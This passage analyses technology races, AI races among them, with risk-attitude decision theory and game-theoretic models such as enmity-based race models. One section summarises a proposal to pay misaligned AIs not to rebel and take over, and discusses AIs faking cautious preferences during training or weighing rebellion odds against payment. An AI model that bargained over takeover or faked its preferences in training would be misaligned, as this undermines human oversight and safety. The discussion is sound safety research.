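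In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka faced a similar difficulty in the debate over nuclear deterrence. Keeping nuclear weapons risked nuclear war, while giving them up risked Soviet domination. Maximin would favour disarmament if war was the worse of the two. Kavka thought that both were disasters, and that a decision-maker without reliable numbers could still judge which was more likely. His disaster avoidance principle is to choose the action with the lowest probability of disaster. He judged domination after disarmament more likely than war under deterrence, so he favoured deterrence.

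The race game shows how much this principle depends on what counts as a disaster. If only the catastrophe counts, pausing is better whenever there is some chance that the rival will pause, because no catastrophe can happen if both sides pause. If losing the race also counts, then at q = 20% a side should pause only if it thinks the rival is more than 67% likely to pause. If the rival builds, a side that pauses is certain to suffer one disaster or the other.

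Buchak's approach can give priority to the worst outcome without ignoring its probability. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) allows the worst outcomes to have infinite weight but compares gambles in pairs, so equal chances of the same disaster can cancel. With one function he considers, −log(1 − P), a player never builds alone if pausing is perfectly safe. If pausing carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, she builds only if building keeps the total risk below about 1.6%, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would accept up to 10.9%. This rule gives an answer where maximin gives none, but the answer depends on the function, and there is little evidence about which one to use.

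### The case for keeping the axioms

Defenders of expected utility argue that people who break independence can't stick to their own plans. Suppose a player with r(P) = P² has a 50% chance of getting an opportunity to build alone at a 4% risk, and that otherwise the status quo will continue. In advance, a plan to build is worth −0.13, so she plans to refuse. If the opportunity arrives, building is worth 0.22, so she builds. Her values and her estimate of the danger haven't changed, but in advance her chance of victory was only 48%, which squaring reduced to 23%.

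Someone could profit from this by selling her, for a small fee, a contract that forbids her to build, then charging her another fee to cancel it if the opportunity arrives. She would end up where she would have been without the contract, but poorer. This is a sure-loss argument. An expected-utility maximiser is safe from such trades because she finds the opportunity equally attractive before and after it arrives.

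The argument is weaker than it seems, because a player who foresees that she will pay to get out of the contract has no reason to buy it. She could also resolve to keep to her original plan, although it is not obvious why she should act on a preference she no longer has. Buchak argues that none of the arguments from sure loss succeeds, and that people with different attitudes to risk can all pursue their aims consistently. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak considers maximising expected utility rational but not required.

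Even if the player is not irrational, her change of mind matters for agreements. Two governments could sincerely promise to pause, and each could still want to build when it saw a chance to build alone. An agreement that made building impossible would serve them better than a promise.

These arguments do not threaten a player who rejects only continuity, because she still obeys independence and her plans are consistent.

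Another defence of the critics' position is that averages make sense only for repeated choices, and extinction can happen only once. *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games* (Yekkehkhany, Murray and Nagi, 2020) uses this reasoning to replace maximising expected payoffs with choosing the action most likely to give the highest payoff in a single round. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't assume that choices are repeated. The new rule is also a poor guide to catastrophes, although it is meant to be risk-averse. If the rival pauses, building alone has a probability of 1 − q of giving a higher payoff than pausing, so a player following the rule builds whenever the risk q is below 50%, however bad the catastrophe is.

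### Equilibrium without expected utility

Giving up independence also affects the definition of equilibrium. Some games have a Nash equilibrium only if players randomise. For example, an inspector who always checks a laboratory wastes effort if the laboratory is honest, but a laboratory that knows it will not be checked may cheat. In the usual solution, each side randomises with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its actions. An expected-utility maximiser who is indifferent between two actions doesn't mind randomising between them.

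Other players may dislike randomising. For the player with r(P) = P², building alone and mutual pausing are both worth 0 at her critical probability of 5.1%, but a coin toss between them is worth −0.23, so she prefers either option to the toss. *Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) shows that a game with such players may have no Nash equilibrium. In the paper's example, two players each choose between two actions, and one wins money from the other if their choices match, with a larger prize for one of the matches. Whatever definite choices they make, one of them would gain by switching, and a player who dislikes randomising will not mix the two actions.

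Crawford's solution is an equilibrium in beliefs, in which each player holds a probability for what the other will do and gives positive probability only to the other's best replies. Each player can now choose a definite action while the other remains unsure which it is. Crawford proves that every game with finitely many actions, known payoffs and continuous preferences has such an equilibrium. If no player dislikes mixing, an equilibrium in beliefs is the same as a Nash equilibrium. An earlier result gave conditions under which players reach an equilibrium in beliefs, and *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) extends it to many kinds of preferences that violate expected utility.

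People seem to differ in their attitude to mixing. Crawford describes an experiment by Coombs and Huang in which 45% of the observations were inconsistent with expected utility. Of these, 59% fitted a liking for mixing and 41% a dislike. Later experiments found a roughly equal split. This difference also matters for the sure-loss argument. The economist Jerry Green devised a series of trades that leaves a player worse off, but Crawford explains that the trades work on players who like mixing. Players with r(P) = P² would avoid the loss from Green's trades, though not from the contract described above.

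The race game always has an equilibrium in pure strategies, even with these changes. Building is still dominant below q*, and above q* there are two such equilibria, one in which both sides pause and one in which both build. At q = 20%, the Stag Hunt also has an equilibrium in beliefs for players with r(P) = P². Each thinks the other is about 10% likely to pause and is therefore indifferent between pausing and building, but neither randomizes.

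Changes of mind are harder to handle when players have private information, such as a side's own estimate of the danger. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) lets players revise their attitudes to risk when they learn something privately. Each player starts with a rule that can be read as taking the highest expected loss over a set of probabilities, much as in maxmin expected utility. What she learns and the strategies she had expected everyone to follow determine her revised rule. Liu proves that an equilibrium exists. If the strategies used for the revision are an equilibrium after the players learn their information, they were also an equilibrium beforehand, so nobody regrets the original plan.

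Liu avoids Crawford's problem by averaging over randomised actions in the ordinary way and applying caution only to private information. The model assumes that every player knows the others' initial attitudes to risk. In a real race, a government may not know how its rival estimates the danger or how it responds to it, and Liu's equilibrium covers only uncertainty about the rival's estimate.

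## How the shape of the utility function changes what players do

A player who satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can still be risk-seeking or risk-averse about money. A modeller who uses money payoffs assumes that these attitudes make little difference to what players do. In the race game, that assumption can be badly wrong when the other side pauses. It is safer when the other side builds, but only if a second builder adds no danger.

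### One race, three games

Suppose each side has wealth of 1. Victory would raise it to 10, defeat would cut it to 0.5, and the catastrophe, which has a probability of 20%, would leave both sides with 0.01. These numbers are invented for illustration. Both sides have the utility function with constant gamma, which gives present wealth a utility of 0. If gamma is 1, W is ln 10, or 2.30, L is −0.69 and D is 4.61.

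| gamma | Build alone | Both pause | Both build | Pause alone | q* | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 0 | 3.20 | −0.60 | 90% | Deadlock |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0 | −0.28 | −1.48 | 33% | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 2 | −19.08 | 0 | −19.84 | −20.60 | 0.9% | Stag Hunt |

The outcomes and probabilities are the same in every row, and all these players rank the four levels of wealth in the same order. Yet the risk-neutral players want to race, the players with logarithmic utility race but would prefer that both stop, and the players with gamma = 2 will pause if each trusts the other to pause. The game is a Deadlock when gamma is below about 0.91 and a Stag Hunt when it is above about 1.19, so economists who disagree only about whether gamma is closer to 0.8 or 1.3 would give opposite advice about this race.

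The result depends heavily on using 0.01 for the wealth of an extinct population, and it is hard to say what that number should be. The next table gives q* for three values of this wealth.

| Wealth after the catastrophe | gamma = 0 | gamma = 1 | gamma = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 33% | 0.90% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 25% | 0.09% |

Reducing what a catastrophe leaves a player barely changes the risk she will accept if she is risk-neutral, because she can't lose more than the 1 she has, and victory would bring her 9. At gamma = 2, each tenfold reduction in the amount left cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of ten. Weitzman found the same sensitivity for climate change. With logarithmic utility, the amount left can also change the form of the game, which is a Deadlock at 0.1 and a Stag Hunt below 0.0001.

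We can avoid assigning a level of wealth to the dead by using Jones's approach, in which a year of life is worth six years of consumption. D is then 6 for every gamma, and curvature affects only the values of victory and defeat. At a 20% risk, the three values of gamma still produce a Deadlock, a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt, in that order, with q* now at 60%, 28% and 13%, as in the earlier table for a tenfold gain. So curvature can change the type of game just by making a tenfold gain in wealth less attractive, even without an extreme value for the catastrophe.

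Two cautious sides can find it much easier to cooperate in one Stag Hunt than in another. When gamma = 2 and the catastrophe is set at 0.01, a side should pause if it thinks the other is at least 4% likely to pause. When D is 6, the threshold is 61%. Two wary governments would probably manage to pause in the first game but might well fail to in the second.

### When the rival builds

None of these players would pause against a rival that builds, whatever the curvature of their utility functions, because an even chance of 10 or 0.5 is better than a certain 0.5 for anyone who prefers more wealth to less.

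The shape of the utility function can change how a player responds if a second builder adds danger. Suppose one builder still brings a 20% risk, and the catastrophe again leaves 0.01. A risk-neutral player facing a builder would join in unless that raised the risk above 92%. With logarithmic utility the limit is 42%. At gamma = 2 it is 20.8%, so an increase of less than one percentage point is enough to make her accept defeat. The results for very cautious players therefore depend on the assumption that a second builder adds no risk, while those for risk-neutral players hardly do.

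### A curved version of Tan's race

The loss from ruin cancels for Tan's risk-neutral states. Tan doesn't consider curved utility, so the calculations here are an extension of the model.

Give each state wealth of 100, and keep the earlier deployment cost of 10 and 20% risk of ruin. The follower gets no share of the prize. In a catastrophe the follower loses D and the leader loses D plus the 10 it has already spent. A risk-neutral state minds losing that 10 equally whether it is rich or ruined. A state with logarithmic utility minds it much more when it has little left. It deploys first only if the value V of a safe system satisfies

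0.8 × ln((90 + V) / 100) > 0.2 × ln((100 − D) / (90 − D)).

The left side is the benefit of leading if the system is safe, and the right side is the burden of the sunk cost if it isn't.

| Loss in a catastrophe (D) | Risk-neutral threshold for V | Logarithmic threshold for V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 15.7 |
| 80 | 12.5 | 28.9 |
| 89 | 12.5 | 92.1 |

The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again. For a prize of 20, the state with logarithmic utility stops wanting to lead once D is above about 68. It holds back because leading means spending 10 on deployment, and that 10 would matter much more to the state if it were ruined. This differs from fear of ruin in the usual sense, since the state faces ruin whether it leads or follows.

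That reason no longer applies if the catastrophe is extinction. It leaves the leader and the follower equally badly off, even though the leader has paid a bill, so the two outcomes have the same utility and cancel, whatever the shape of the utility function. The choice then depends only on wealth when the system is safe, which is 90 + V for the leader and 100 for the follower. Any state that prefers more wealth to less will lead if V is above 10.

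In the original result, raising the risk to 80% lifted the threshold to 50. If only survivors care about the 10, the threshold stays at 10 at any risk short of certainty, which is worse. A warning shot that convinced both states that extinction was likely would then not slow them, as long as each was sure the other would deploy.

Curvature also widens Tan's suicide region, where a state deploys at an expected loss. With gamma = 2 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, a state without a rival would accept a risk of at most one in seven, so it would never deploy at a 20% risk, however large the prize. If a rival were about to deploy, the state would deploy at that risk for any prize above 10, so the suicide region includes every prize above 10.

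### A curved version of Racing to Ruin

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* respond to one another, and curvature in the utility function slows them down. If each firm's owner lives on its profits and values a flow of profit at profit^(1 − gamma), with gamma below 1, then zero profit gives her a utility of 0, the same as a disaster. Once its rival has stopped, a firm stops when the hazard rate reaches the proportional growth rate of its owner's utility. If profit grows at 80% per period, utility grows at (1 − gamma) × 80%. With gamma at 0.5, that is 40%, so the firm stops at a hazard rate of 40% instead of 80%. A risk-neutral firm would stop at the same point if a disaster cost it twice its future profits.

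Fudenberg and Koh prove that reducing the proportional gain from a firm's own progress at every stage cannot move either bound on how far the technology advances outwards. Multiplying the growth of profit by 1 − gamma reduces the gain in this way and leaves their other assumptions intact. The bounds below are for the contest described earlier, in which the hazard rate starts at 20% per period and grows at 40%.

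| gamma | Lower bound (periods) | Upper bound (periods) | Probability of disaster by the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Competition can still leave both owners worse off than an agreement would. If they could agree on a stopping date, they would compare the hazard rate with (1 − gamma) times the prize's 30% growth, and they would never start if gamma were a third or more. Without an agreement, they start in every equilibrium unless gamma is at least 0.75. When gamma is between those values, they develop a technology that both would rather leave alone.

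The formula fails when gamma is 1 or more, because zero profit then has a utility of minus infinity and the owner would refuse any risk. Adding a constant to the utility function, as Jones does, fixes this. The owner then continues while the growth of profit exceeds the hazard rate multiplied by v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The power function used here is the special case in which v is 1/(1 − gamma), so it can't separate the owner's dislike of financial risk from the value she places on staying alive. If v is 6, the highest hazard rate she would accept in this contest is 13%, and she never starts.

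The curvature of the utility function therefore changes what these firms do, but not what Tan's states facing extinction do, because only the firms can expect a rival to stop when they stop.

### What caution does to the set of reasonable actions

The general theorems about risk attitudes in games concern rationalizable actions, and they fit races less well than one might hope. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the others will do, and that belief is consistent with everyone knowing that everyone is rational. In a two-player game, the rationalizable actions are those that remain after repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions until none are left to delete. An action counts as dominated even if only a random mixture of other actions beats it.

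*The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* (Weinstein, 2016) proves that the set of rationalizable actions grows or stays the same when players become more risk-averse, and shrinks or stays the same when they become more fond of risk.

The slide presentation *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion* gives an example about a World Cup final between Argentina and Germany. A bet on either team pays 2 if that team wins and 0 if it loses, and not betting pays a fixed amount, say 0.9. A risk-neutral person should always bet, because backing the team she thinks more likely to win pays at least 1 on average. If her utility is the square root of the money, betting on a team with an even chance gives an expected utility of 0.71, while not betting gives 0.95. She should then stay out if she thinks each team has between a 33% and a 67% chance. Betting on either team is still reasonable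 for someone confident in that team, so risk aversion adds not betting to the reasonable choices without removing any.

The proof uses the same idea. Suppose that, for a cautious player, tossing a coin between two actions beats a third action whatever her rival does. For any given choice by the rival, the third action gives a definite result and the coin toss gives a lottery. A bolder player who ranks results the same way must also prefer the lottery, so the third action is dominated for her too. She therefore loses at least as many actions at each round of deletion, and ends with no more than the cautious player.

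Weinstein shows that the set reaches an upper bound when players are extremely risk-averse and a lower bound when they are extremely risk-seeking. He also finds that in almost all two-player games, players at either extreme hardly randomise in any Nash equilibrium.

In *The comparative statics of dominance*, Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) identify exactly which changes in payoffs always preserve every undominated action. Apart from some degenerate cases, the change must treat each of the rival's possible actions separately, and for each one it must keep the order of the player's payoffs and make the player more cautious. The increase in caution can differ between the rival's actions. For example, a government's undominated actions would stay undominated if it became much more cautious about outcomes where its rival builds and only slightly more cautious about outcomes where its rival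 pauses. An undominated action can become dominated if the change mixes payoffs from different rival actions, as full insurance does when it replaces a player's payoffs with their average.

### Why the theorem doesn't settle the race

Weinstein's theorem assumes that each player's ranking of the combinations of actions stays fixed when her attitude to risk changes. This assumption is natural in the World Cup example, because each combination of a bet and a winner leads to a definite sum. In a race, however, "both build" is a lottery over victory, defeat and ruin, so where a player ranks it depends partly on her attitude to risk. In the wealth example, a risk-neutral player prefers the race to mutual pausing, while a player with logarithmic utility prefers mutual pausing. The theorem therefore does not cover a change from one of these utility functions to the other.

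It is easy to construct a race in which greater caution first makes pausing rationalizable alongside building, then rules out building. Take the same levels of wealth, with a 20% risk if one side builds and 21% if both do. At gamma = 0 or 1, building is dominant. At gamma = 1.5, the game is a Stag Hunt, so both actions are rationalizable. At gamma = 2, pausing is dominant, because even against a builder the extra percentage point of risk outweighs the chance of winning.

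The theorem would hold if we treated nature's choices as part of the situation. A situation would then specify what the rival does, whether the technology is deadly and who would finish first, so every action would have a definite result and more caution could never remove an action. But the player would be free to believe anything about whether the technology is deadly, which would make both building and pausing reasonable at any gamma. We therefore couldn't use the theorem to work out what a player in the race does at a given q.

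### When caution helps a player who randomises

Risk aversion can raise a player's average earnings in games where the only equilibrium requires players to randomize. In the earlier example of the inspector and the laboratory, suppose the laboratory makes 9 million dollars if it cheats without being inspected and 1 million if it cheats and is inspected. If it complies, it makes 5 million without an inspection and 4 million with one. The inspector wants to inspect only if the laboratory cheats.

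In equilibrium, the inspector stays away just often enough to leave the laboratory indifferent between cheating and complying. For a risk-neutral laboratory, that is 43% of the time, and the laboratory makes 4.43 million on average. If the laboratory's utility is the square root of its money, cheating is less attractive, so the inspector has to stay away 57% of the time to make it indifferent again. The laboratory cheats as often as before, because its cheating rate depends only on what keeps the inspector indifferent. If it cheats a quarter of the time, its average income rises to 4.81 million.

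Engelmann and Steiner (2006), in *The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games*, prove that this always happens when a player prefers the same one of the opponent's two actions, whatever she does herself. The laboratory meets this condition because it always prefers not to be inspected. The opponent has to make the riskier action more attractive, and can do so only by more often taking the action the player prefers.

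When the action a player wants from her opponent depends on her own action, caution can help or hurt her. It helps if her relative risk is larger than the opponent's relative incentive. Relative risk is how much more the opponent's choice matters to the player when she takes the riskier action than when she takes the safer one, and relative incentive is how much more it matters to the opponent. If all the payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution, more caution raises a player's average income in over three quarters of the games with a mixed equilibrium, though in some of them only while the caution is slight. Engelmann and Steiner measure money and do not claim that the cautious player is happier. *On the Effect of Risk Aversion in Bimatrix Games* (Berden and Peters, 2006) also establishes when greater risk aversion benefits or harms a player, including in coordination games.

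In the Stag Hunt, which also has a mixed equilibrium, each side always wants the other to pause. It ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as both pause, build alone, both build, pause alone. The same result would apply if these payoffs were definite sums. Pausing would be the riskier action, and a more cautious side would face a rival that paused more often.

The race gives the opposite result. With the original 20% risk, whether one side builds or both do, the rival pauses 26% of the time in the mixed equilibrium if the player's gamma is 1.5, and only 4% of the time if it is 2. A more cautious player finds building alone far worse, so she needs much less assurance that the rival will pause before she is willing to pause herself. The 26% and 4% are the probabilities of the rival pausing that leave her indifferent between building and pausing. They measure how much trust she needs and aren't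 forecasts, because if she thought the rival even slightly more likely to pause, she would want to pause for certain.

### When caution hurts a bargainer

A risk-averse bargainer normally gets less money, as in Rasmusen's model. Suppose two people divide 100 dollars by Nash's rule, which picks the division with the largest product of utility gains. If both are risk-neutral, they get 50 dollars each. If one person's utility is instead the square root of the money she gets, she receives about 33 dollars and the other receives about 67. The usual explanation is that a risk-averse bargainer is more afraid of getting no deal.

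In *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, Volij and Winter (2002) point out that this result is odd because the bargainers divide the 100 dollars for certain and Nash's theory contains no probability of breakdown. The economist Alvin Roth suggested that each bargainer faces "strategic risk" because she doesn't know what the other will do, but Nash's theory doesn't include that risk either.

Roth and Uriel Rothblum found an exception in which facing a more risk-averse opponent can be a disadvantage, which arises when the possible agreements include lotteries. In a made-up example, two people with wealth of 100 each can do nothing or agree to a venture in which one will gain 100 and the other will lose 50. They bargain over the odds. If both are risk-neutral, Nash's rule gives each an even chance of winning, and each expects to gain 25. If one has logarithmic utility, an even chance is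 no better for her than doing nothing, since doubling and halving her wealth cancel out in utility. She will agree only to better odds, and Nash's rule gives her a 58% chance. She now expects to gain 37.5 and the other only 12.5.

Caution can weaken or strengthen a bargainer's position, depending on whether the danger lies in failing to agree or in the agreement itself. Two governments negotiating a pause would be choosing between a fairly safe agreement and a dangerous race, and the more cautious one would probably concede more. If they were negotiating to build the technology together, the agreement itself could lead to ruin, and the more cautious government could hold out for better terms.

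The effect of caution on bargaining also depends on the kind of caution. Volij and Winter study bargainers who follow the economist Menahem Yaari's dual theory, in which utility is linear in money and caution comes from how people weight probabilities. This is Buchak's formula with money in place of utility. If two bargainers of this type are both cautious, Nash's division stays the same when one becomes more cautious. If both are fond of risk, the one who becomes fonder of it gets a smaller share, the reverse of the usual pattern. Two governments could refuse the same gamble, one because its utility is curved and the other because it gives more weight to bad outcomes, and a negotiator would do well to treat them differently.

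### Paying an AI not to rebel

Someone who can shape a player's preferences might deliberately choose the curvature of its utility function. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes this for AI systems. Its example is an AI that has ended up with a goal its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips. The AI can cooperate in return for payment, or rebel and try to take over the world. If it is risk-neutral about resources and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, it will reject any offer below half the universe. If it has strongly diminishing marginal utility, a small payment may be enough.

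Forethought recommends training AIs towards the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because a given gamble in dollars is equally attractive at any level of wealth. With constant gamma, by contrast, a player accepts larger gambles as she gets richer. Forethought's function also runs from 0 for an AI with nothing to a ceiling of 1, so neither ruin nor total victory has an infinite value.

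In the main example, α is 0.01. The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning everything and will otherwise leave it with nothing. It thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay if it cooperates. Controlling the universe has a utility of almost exactly 1, so rebellion is worth about 0.5. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) for an offer of x dollars, so the AI cooperates if the offer is at least about $394. Spread over time at a 10% discount rate, that is about 10 cents a day.

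The necessary offer depends mainly on which of the two probabilities is larger. If the AI thought payment was 90% likely, 81 dollars would be enough. If it put the chance of success at 90% and the chance of payment at 91%, it would need about 451 dollars. If it thought success was more likely than payment, no sum would be enough. An AI that is 10,000 times less risk-averse (α = 0.000001) needs about 3.94 million dollars in the main example, or roughly 1,000 dollars a day. Forethought argues that a day's work from a superintelligent AI would be worth much more than that.

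Developers could also pay an AI for useful work. Suppose proving a safety result would cut the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe to do it, while the AI with α = 0.01 would want $1.99. Developers could also offer an AI money to spend as it liked, and its purchases might show that it had unintended goals.

These preferences are far more cautious than any in the race examples. An AI with α at 0.01 would refuse a 50-50 chance of losing 70 dollars or winning any sum, however large, even if it already had a million dollars. Forethought admits that these preferences look a little silly but argues that they are stable. They satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so nobody can exploit the AI with the kind of series of trades used against people who violate the independence axiom. An AI that refuses a gamble once would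 also refuse any number of independent copies of it.

More risk aversion isn't always better, because it can lead an AI to steal rather than work. For example, an AI might have to choose between stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success and working for a 51% chance of $394. With a risk aversion α of 0.01, it would work. With α above about 0.07, it would steal, because it would care about getting some money and hardly at all about the amount.

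Forethought also discusses how an AI that is cautious about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the risk of a terrible future. It might even try to cause human extinction to rule out something worse. Paying the AI makes it more willing to follow the instruction if it could use the payment to do a little good even when things go badly. If it is 90% sure that it could, it will follow an instruction that makes the terrible future up to about ten times as likely, but it would need to be 99.9% sure to follow one that makes that future a thousand times as likely. Forethought therefore advises against combining this caution with the goal of maximising welfare, and prefers to combine it with following instructions within limits.

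The biggest doubt is whether the training would work when the stakes were high and real. Rewarding the right choice between two small gambles is easy, since a developer can calculate which has the higher expected utility. Forethought reports early experiments in which language models that learned caution at low stakes kept much of it, though not all, at astronomically high stakes. But those stakes were hypothetical, and a developer can't safely offer a real opportunity to take over the world as a test. An AI that already wanted vast resources, and understood that it was in training, could also choose the cautious gambles until training ended.

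Even if the training worked, a cautious AI might cooperate only until it was nearly certain of winning. A bolder AI would be more likely to rebel early and fail, which would be dangerous but would warn its developers. Forethought accepts that payment won't restrain an AI that is confident of success, but hopes developers can pay for confessions and safety research before the AI reaches that point. Some of that research would be hard to judge, and an AI that works only for money has no reason to do it better than its employers can check, so Forethought suggests paying later, once people can evaluate the work. In the main example, a five-year delay raises the necessary offer from $394 to about $633.

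The proposal assumes that cooperation is a fairly safe choice for the AI, but a rival AI could make it unsafe. Suppose an AI is 90% sure that humans would pay, but thinks there is an even chance that a rival will take over first and end the payments. Its chance of being paid is then 45%. If it could rebel now with a 50% chance of success, and success would prevent the rival's takeover, it would rebel however large the offer, because its caution would lead it to choose the better odds over a larger payment.

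## Assuming that all players value the catastrophe alike

The race game gives both sides the same payoffs, and so do most models of technology races. This can mean three things. The players may have the same utility function, so that any two of them would make the same choices in the same position. Two rival firms can be alike in this way while each wants the other to lose. The players may only assign the same utility to the catastrophe, such as 0 or −1. Or they may have one common objective, such as the good of humanity, so that none of them cares who wins. Two scientists with that objective can still disagree about whether to publish a discovery.

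### The same utility function

The best-known argument for giving everyone the same utility function comes from the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker. In 1977 they argued that explaining differences in behaviour by differences in tastes explains very little, because some taste would fit any behaviour. They proposed to assume that people have the same tastes, and to look for explanations in prices, incomes and what people have learned. For example, someone who listens to more and more music may have learned to get more out of each hour.

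People with the same utility function can have different critical probabilities. With Jones's function at gamma = 2, someone with average consumption has a q* of 13% if victory would multiply consumption by ten. Someone with half the average consumption has a q* of 26%, and someone with twice the average has 6.5%. A risk-neutral person with average consumption, whose utility function is different, would also have a q* of 13% if victory raised consumption by only 90%. So a modeller who follows Stigler and Becker still has to work out each player's circumstances, and will usually find that payoffs differ between players.

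Stigler and Becker's rule is useful because it stops modellers from inventing a reckless leader whenever they need one. It works less well when people in similar positions disagree. Chanel's respondents were nearly all colleagues in the same field, but they disagreed about the pill. Stigler and Becker could reply that some respondents had children and others didn't, and that children are part of a person's circumstances. But if circumstances include everything that might affect the answer, the assumption no longer helps a modeller choose a number.

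People may also behave differently because they have different beliefs. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts point out in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that AI developers may disagree about how likely a disaster is and differ in their aversion to risk. A player who declines to build alone might put the risk at 20% and think the catastrophe 5 times as bad as victory is good, or put the risk at 2% and think it 60 times as bad. We can't tell which from the decision alone.

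### The same number for the catastrophe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's utility is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

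The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so setting every team's payoff to 0 for a disaster and 1 for victory assumes only that each team prefers victory. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses 0 for victory, −e for defeat and −1 for a disaster. These are the same payoffs minus one, so the teams' choices don't change.

Once both ends of the scale are fixed, though, the number for defeat has a definite meaning. A team with enmity e is indifferent between certain defeat and a gamble that brings disaster with probability e and victory otherwise. Enmity is therefore a critical risk, like q*, except that the alternative to the gamble is defeat instead of the status quo. In the race game it equals (W − L)/(W + D), or 14% with the original payoffs. Giving every team the same e is a substantive claim about the teams, because it means they would all run the same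 risk of disaster to turn defeat into victory. Armstrong and colleagues note that a more refined model could let enmity vary.

Readers who discussed the model online disagreed about what its units mean. One suggested that it would apply equally well to a superweapon or to easy bioengineering. Another thought AI was different, because the winner of an AI race wins everything. Someone replied that the winner gets only 1 unit of utility. That is correct, but the model assigns 1 to the best outcome, whatever it is, so the number doesn't measure how large the prize is. The discussion came closer to the real issue when one reader remarked that coming second in a nuclear arms race isn't so bad, and another asked whether that would still seem true if Hitler had taken the bomb more seriously. That exchange was about e, which depends on who the rival is.

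### Enmity and information

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, since the winner matters only if the AI works. But the team would have won anyway in a fraction 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by x. The gain and the cost are equal when

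s = μ / (e × n).

If this value is above 1, the teams take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
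| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity makes disaster more likely in every column. Information also increases the risk, which Armstrong and his co-authors found surprising. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to do the same.

Reducing enmity almost to zero doesn't always make the race safe. With two teams and an enmity of 0.01, the risk is about 1% if each team knows both teams' capabilities, but 34% if each knows only its own. A weak team that knows only its own capability hardly minds losing, but if it took more precautions, it would lose mainly to teams that are even weaker and, in this equilibrium, even less careful.

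The finding about information depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the original model, the slightest lead guarantees victory. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) let chance also affect who wins. They find that revealing everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only if small leads are highly decisive. In less decisive races, revealing them is often safer, because most teams discover that they are far apart and take more care. Enmity still increases the risk in their model.

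If teams can differ in enmity and every team knows all the capabilities, the leading team's safety level depends on the second team's enmity and not on its own. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. The second team can win only if its safety is more than 0.2 below the leader's, and it will try to do so only if the leader's safety is above 0.2/e, where e is the second team's enmity. The leader can therefore keep its safety at 50% if e is 0.4, but only at 25% if e is 0.8. Even a leader with no ill will towards anyone would run a 75% risk of disaster in the second case, because otherwise a rival that takes even fewer precautions would win.

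### Common fate

Wealth and borders protect nobody from extinction, which is a good reason to give the players the same physical outcome. It doesn't justify equal payoffs, because that outcome can matter more to one player than to another. A ruler who expects to lose power if a rival wins has less to lose in the catastrophe than one who expects to retire in peace. If both value victory equally, the first will accept a greater risk of catastrophe to avoid defeat.

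The argument that the players share a common fate is a better defence of Tan's model, in which the loss D cancels as long as ruin is equally bad for a state no matter who causes it. Even in that model, one state's D could be ten times the other's.

Stafford and colleagues, whose paper is also a preliminary draft, treat enmity as a feature of the relationship between two states. They think Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weak version that it understands fairly well, or deploy a more powerful version that is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster.

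They find that greater enmity never reduces the risk of disaster, but the effects of most other factors depend on the circumstances. For example, a state that is behind usually holds back if enmity is moderate, so the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up. If enmity is high and the state is not too far behind, it gambles on an unsafe version, so the race becomes safer when it catches up. A modeller who gave every pair of states the same enmity could therefore be wrong about whether closing the gap makes a race safer or more dangerous.

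Enmity also affects whether safer technology helps. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above that, there is an equilibrium in which the state that is behind waits, and above about 20% there is one in which the leader waits too. Making the technology slightly safer can remove these equilibria and so increase the risk over the whole race.

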